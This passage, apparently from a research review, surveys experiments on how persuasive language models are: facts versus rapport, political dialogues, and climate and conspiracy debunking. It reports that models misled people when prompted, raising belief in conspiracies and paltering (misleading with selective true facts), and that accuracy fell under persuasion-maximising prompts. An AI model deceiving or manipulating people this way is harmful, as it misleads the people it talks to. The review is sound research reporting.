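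The researchers balanced the sample to include 25 cases of each of four combinations, in which the human comment conveyed either knowledge or trust and the GPT reply conveyed either trust alone or both trust and knowledge. Judges preferred the GPT reply at about the same rate in all four, even when it conveyed only trust and the human comment conveyed knowledge. With 25 cases per combination, a share near 83 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the study rules out a very large effect of knowledge but could easily have missed a moderate one.

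Crowdworkers' agreement with a message's position explains some of their preference for the GPT replies, but not most of it. They agreed with 92 of the GPT replies and 66 of the human comments. In the 42 cases where they agreed with only one of the two, they chose that one 37 times. In the other 58, where they agreed with both or neither, they still chose the GPT reply 49 times (84 percent).

Other differences could matter more. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote each reply as a complete answer to the post, whereas a human comment counted as successful if its author earned a delta anywhere later in the same exchange. Some human comments may therefore have been one step in a longer argument, and less persuasive when shown alone. Fluency and tidy organization may also have helped GPT.

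The two studies together support a narrower claim about knowledge. In the climate experiment, one model wrote all the arguments, all for the same conclusion, and judges preferred the factual ones. In the other study, which compared GPT-3.5-turbo with Reddit users, the presence of knowledge made no visible difference to which writer judges preferred. Both findings can be right, because the climate experiment held constant much of what differs between those writers.

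All three models in the Reddit comparison are several generations old. GPT-4 was already available, but Dönmez and Falenska chose the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo after they automatically scored replies to 50 posts and found no significant difference in effectiveness between the two. Newer models may use more facts by default, and the gap in knowledge may have shrunk or disappeared.

The crowdworkers' preference also isn't evidence that GPT would have changed more minds. The human comments had helped persuade the posters themselves, but no poster saw the GPT replies. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that workers judging someone else's post "can only speculate" about what would persuade its author.

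People are not very good at guessing which messages will persuade others. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers measured the effects of 172 real campaign messages by randomly assigning 23,167 people to read some of them or none. They then asked 21,247 members of the public and 1,524 political professionals to predict which messages had worked. Both groups did barely better than chance. Telling an angry argument from a factual one may be easier than predicting the effects of polished campaign messages, so the result casts less doubt on the judges' low ranking of conflict than on finer distinctions, such as the order of status, trust and support.

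GPT also looks less persuasive when researchers measure changes in attitude than it does from the 83 percent figure. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 shifted readers' views roughly as much as messages by ordinary people, and that messages a person had picked from a set of five were not significantly more persuasive than unpicked ones.

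## Whether facts or rapport change what people believe

People can call an argument convincing and still keep the opinion they had. To measure whether an argument changes minds, researchers ask participants how far they agree with a statement, choose at random who receives the argument, and then ask again. The belief change it caused is:

effect = average agreement after the argument − average agreement in a control group without it

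Suppose one group sees an argument and a control group doesn't, and both start at an average of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Afterwards the first group averages 62 and the control group 53. The first group moved 12 points, but the control group moved 3 without seeing the argument, so the argument's effect is 9 points.

This is a stricter test than the one Breum and colleagues gave their human judges, because an experiment with a control group can find an effect of zero. Their judges had to choose one of two texts even if neither would have persuaded anyone. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that ratings of how effective a message seems may overstate persuasion, because people answer hypothetically or give the answer that looks good. Stated attitudes have a similar weakness, since participants may guess what the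 researchers hope to see, but participants are at least asked about their own views.

Attempts to change beliefs about climate change can have small effects. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 skeptics read either a newspaper article on climate change or an unrelated one. The climate article raised belief that climate change is urgent by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average reader from the middle of the control group to about its 59th percentile. An index that also included policy support, actions and donations rose by only 0.07 standard deviations.

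### Taking the facts away

The closest test of facts against rapport followed from an earlier study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In that study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to them. Their belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect remained two months later. But participants received facts, personal attention and a patient listener all at once, and any of these might have caused the change.

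*Just the facts*, a 2025 preprint by the same three researchers, tested which parts of the dialogue reduce belief. The researchers gave 1,297 people one of eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4. Belief still fell when they told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, asked participants to debate it, or had the model keep its answers concise. It also fell when the model offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when they told the model to persuade without presenting counterevidence.

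Facts changed people's beliefs even without persuasive effort, which did not work on its own. However, with eight groups of roughly 160 people each, the experiment could have missed a small effect of persuasion without evidence. The researchers also analyzed the model's tactics and found that only those based on reasoning significantly accounted for belief change. This is weaker evidence because they did not randomly assign the tactics within a conversation, and receptive participants may have led the model to use more reasoning.

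*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also tested the effect of removing facts, using chatbots that argued for election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American chatbot was told to be respectful and build rapport as well as to use facts, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. In Canada and Poland, some participants talked to a chatbot told to avoid facts and evidence. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, this cut the effect on candidate preference by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland.

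The results for voting intentions are less clear. Canadians who talked to the model supporting Pierre Poilievre became 7.2 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him when it used facts, and 2.5 points more likely when it didn't. For Mark Carney and both Polish candidates, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions with and without facts. This measure may have been too coarse, since many people can warm to a candidate without switching their vote. Still, some persuasion occurred without facts, unlike in the conspiracy experiment. Perhaps a choice between candidates depends more on character and loyalty than a belief about a past event does.

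Trust in the speaker also matters, at least when people have a reason to withhold it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive when people were first warned that its training data leaned toward the other party. But it doesn't seem to matter much whether people think the speaker is a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the debunking worked even when participants took the AI for a human. Neither result shows whether a model is more persuasive when it expresses trust in its listener, as the trust prompt in the climate experiment required.

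### Counting the facts

The largest experiments compared facts with other ways of persuading instead of removing the facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 LLMs on 707 British political issues. They collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, some of whom had more than one conversation. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared participants' attitudes afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

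For each conversation, they randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The others told it to:

- present a lot of facts and evidence (the information prompt);
- draw out the person's views and listen before arguing, a method known as deep canvassing;
- tell stories and share personal experiences;
- show that similar or important people agree;
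- appeal to the listener's own moral values;
- argue in the style of a parliamentary debate;
- choose freely among all of these strategies.

The information prompt moved people by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, 27 percent more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Deep canvassing is probably the closest of the eight prompts to support and trust, so its poor result is evidence against rapport. But a model that uses its first turns to listen has fewer left for arguments, so deep canvassing might have done better in a longer conversation.

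Hackenburg and colleagues then measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. If that rate held, 15 extra claims would add 4.5 points, though later claims in a conversation may well add less than earlier ones.

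To estimate how much of the difference between conditions density could explain, they first predicted the average number of claims for every combination of model, prompt, training and personalization. They then checked how much this prediction improved a statistical model of people's final attitudes, and compared the improvement with the best that knowing the condition could achieve:

share explained = (fit with density − fit without it) / (best possible fit − fit without it)

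If, for illustration, the fit were 0.700 without density, 0.704 with it and 0.709 at best, density would account for 0.004 of the possible 0.009 improvement, or 44 percent. The researchers report that same share across all conditions. It rises to 75 percent for models that had received their developers' own post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant). These figures concern why some experimental conditions persuaded more than others, not why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

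These results also don't prove that the claims themselves changed people's attitudes. The researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, and an information prompt may also make a model sound more expert or write more. Length is a problem in the climate experiment too. Still, the human judges' preference for knowledge in that experiment seems less likely to be a product of choosing between texts, now that a similar instruction has ranked first in a study that measured attitudes.

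### Persuasive without being true

The models' claims were mostly accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81 percent of them above 50 on a 100-point accuracy scale. But the settings that increased persuasion usually reduced accuracy. Under the information prompt, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent for the March 2025 GPT-4o and, in one of the studies, from 70 to 56 percent for GPT-4.5.

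Hackenburg and colleagues found little support for one explanation, that false claims persuade better because a model can invent whatever its argument needs. Llama-3.1-405B was slightly less persuasive when told to use fabricated information than when given the ordinary information prompt, though the difference was not significant. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, more inaccurate claims did not go with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

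Falsehoods may therefore be a side effect of making more claims. A model pushed to produce more facts probably runs out of those it can state reliably and starts producing less reliable ones. In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, or roughly six or seven per conversation. Across all conversations, they made an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate, or roughly one per conversation.

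Listeners did not reliably resist false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version without safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. These figures compare belief before and after the conversation, without a control group, but a general drift in one direction could not explain both the rises and the falls.

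Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and the model making them as more collaborative. Despite these higher ratings, that model did not shift people's beliefs significantly further in either experiment than the model arguing against the conspiracy did.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in belief shrank to 4.8 points, while the fall stayed at 11.2. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it should have argued for the conspiracy, the model did not really do so, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. The instruction gave the truth an advantage, but the model could still increase belief in conspiracies. The claims on both sides were now about equally accurate, and Costello and colleagues describe the remaining effect as paltering, which means misleading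 someone with true statements, for example by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them.

### Climate skeptics and how long the effect lasts

Czarnek and colleagues tested tailored facts about climate change in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*. They asked people for their main reservation about climate change, and 1,947 named one. The most common was that climate change has natural causes (15 percent), followed by feeling overwhelmed (10 percent) and worry about the economic cost of climate policies (8 percent). One group discussed their reservations with an LLM. A second group discussed an irrelevant topic with it, and a third did the same and then read about the scientific consensus.

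The tailored conversation significantly weakened people's conviction in their reservations, but the consensus message did not. Both improved general attitudes to climate action, and the conversation improved them more. Republicans also shifted their views, though less than Democrats and Independents. But only about 290 of the participants gave natural causes as their main reservation, so most were not objecting to the claim the Skeptic was supposed to deny. Comparing the two treatments also can't show whether facts persuade people better than rapport, because both contained facts and the conversation was longer, more personal and more responsive.

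About 35 to 40 percent of the conversation's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the same for GPT-4o on political issues, with 36 to 42 percent remaining. *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, Scimex's summary for journalists of a *Nature Climate Change* study by Hornsey and colleagues, describes the effects on skeptics as small, inconsistent and prone to fade.

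Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, note that Hornsey and colleagues found the effect had disappeared after two weeks. The length of the follow-up can't explain this, because Czarnek and colleagues waited longer and found that more of the effect remained. But Czarnek and colleagues asked about the particular reservation that the model had just addressed, while Hornsey and colleagues asked about climate skepticism in general, which rests on many beliefs that one conversation may not address.

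Their control groups also differed. Czarnek's talked about an unrelated topic, while Hornsey's read a press release about a climate report, which could have changed some minds and so reduced the measured difference between the groups. A small initial effect can seem to vanish even if it fades at the usual rate. For example, if 36 percent of any effect survives, an initial effect of 10 points leaves 3.6 points and an initial effect of 3 points leaves about 1.1. If both studies can detect only effects of at least 1.5 points, the first remaining effect is detectable and the second is not. The designs make this explanation plausible but don't establish it.

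Experiments on wind farms had similarly mixed results. For *Evaluating generative AI’s potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms* (2026), Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues ran two experiments in which a total of 2,405 wind farm opponents each had three rounds of dialogue with ChatGPT. Agreement with misinformation fell and policy support rose, and fact-checking found no clear case of ChatGPT introducing misinformation. But some effects faded, and the conversations did not always work better than static information.

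By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message of only 200 words. If the amount of information matters most, a longer, more detailed text might close much of that gap, and conversation would help mainly by giving people more facts.

Facts alone don't explain one climate result. Remshard and colleagues had 1,201 people already concerned about climate change learn which actions cut emissions most, by talking to a specialized LLM, talking to an ordinary one or searching the web. A fourth group did nothing. The specialized LLM was not significantly better than the web search at teaching people to rank the actions. But it left them about 0.2 standard deviations more willing to take the effective ones, and their better rankings did not explain why they were more willing than the group that did nothing. Facts may be enough to correct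 a belief, while deciding to act may take something else, such as encouragement or advice that suits a person's circumstances. However, the effect was small, and the specialized LLM did not make people significantly more willing to act than the ordinary one did.

### What no experiment has compared

None of these studies used the trust, support or status prompts from the climate experiment, so none directly tests the strategies that worked best on the Skeptic. Removing facts is also a different test from adding warmth. Every Convincer, including the friendly ones, could use evidence, and a friendly argument might persuade better than a cold one with the same evidence. Testing this would require four groups: facts with rapport, facts alone, rapport alone, and neither.

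The Convincer also made a single argument to a Skeptic it knew nothing about, while the people in these experiments could object and get an answer. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the model about a person beforehand added only 0.43 points, but even without that information the model could adapt to what the person wrote. Over several turns, rapport might matter more because it could keep people talking, or less because they would have time to examine the evidence.

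The models were also newer than Llama 2. In the same experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with 1.59 points more persuasion, so these effects may differ in size for a 2023 model or for models released since.

A proper comparison would need roughly 1,200 people in each group, or about 12,000 to test the baseline and all nine social dimensions. Groups of that size could reliably detect a gap of 2.3 points, about the advantage of the information prompt over the basic one, if people's attitudes vary with a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for where they started (16 × (20/2.3)² ≈ 1,200).
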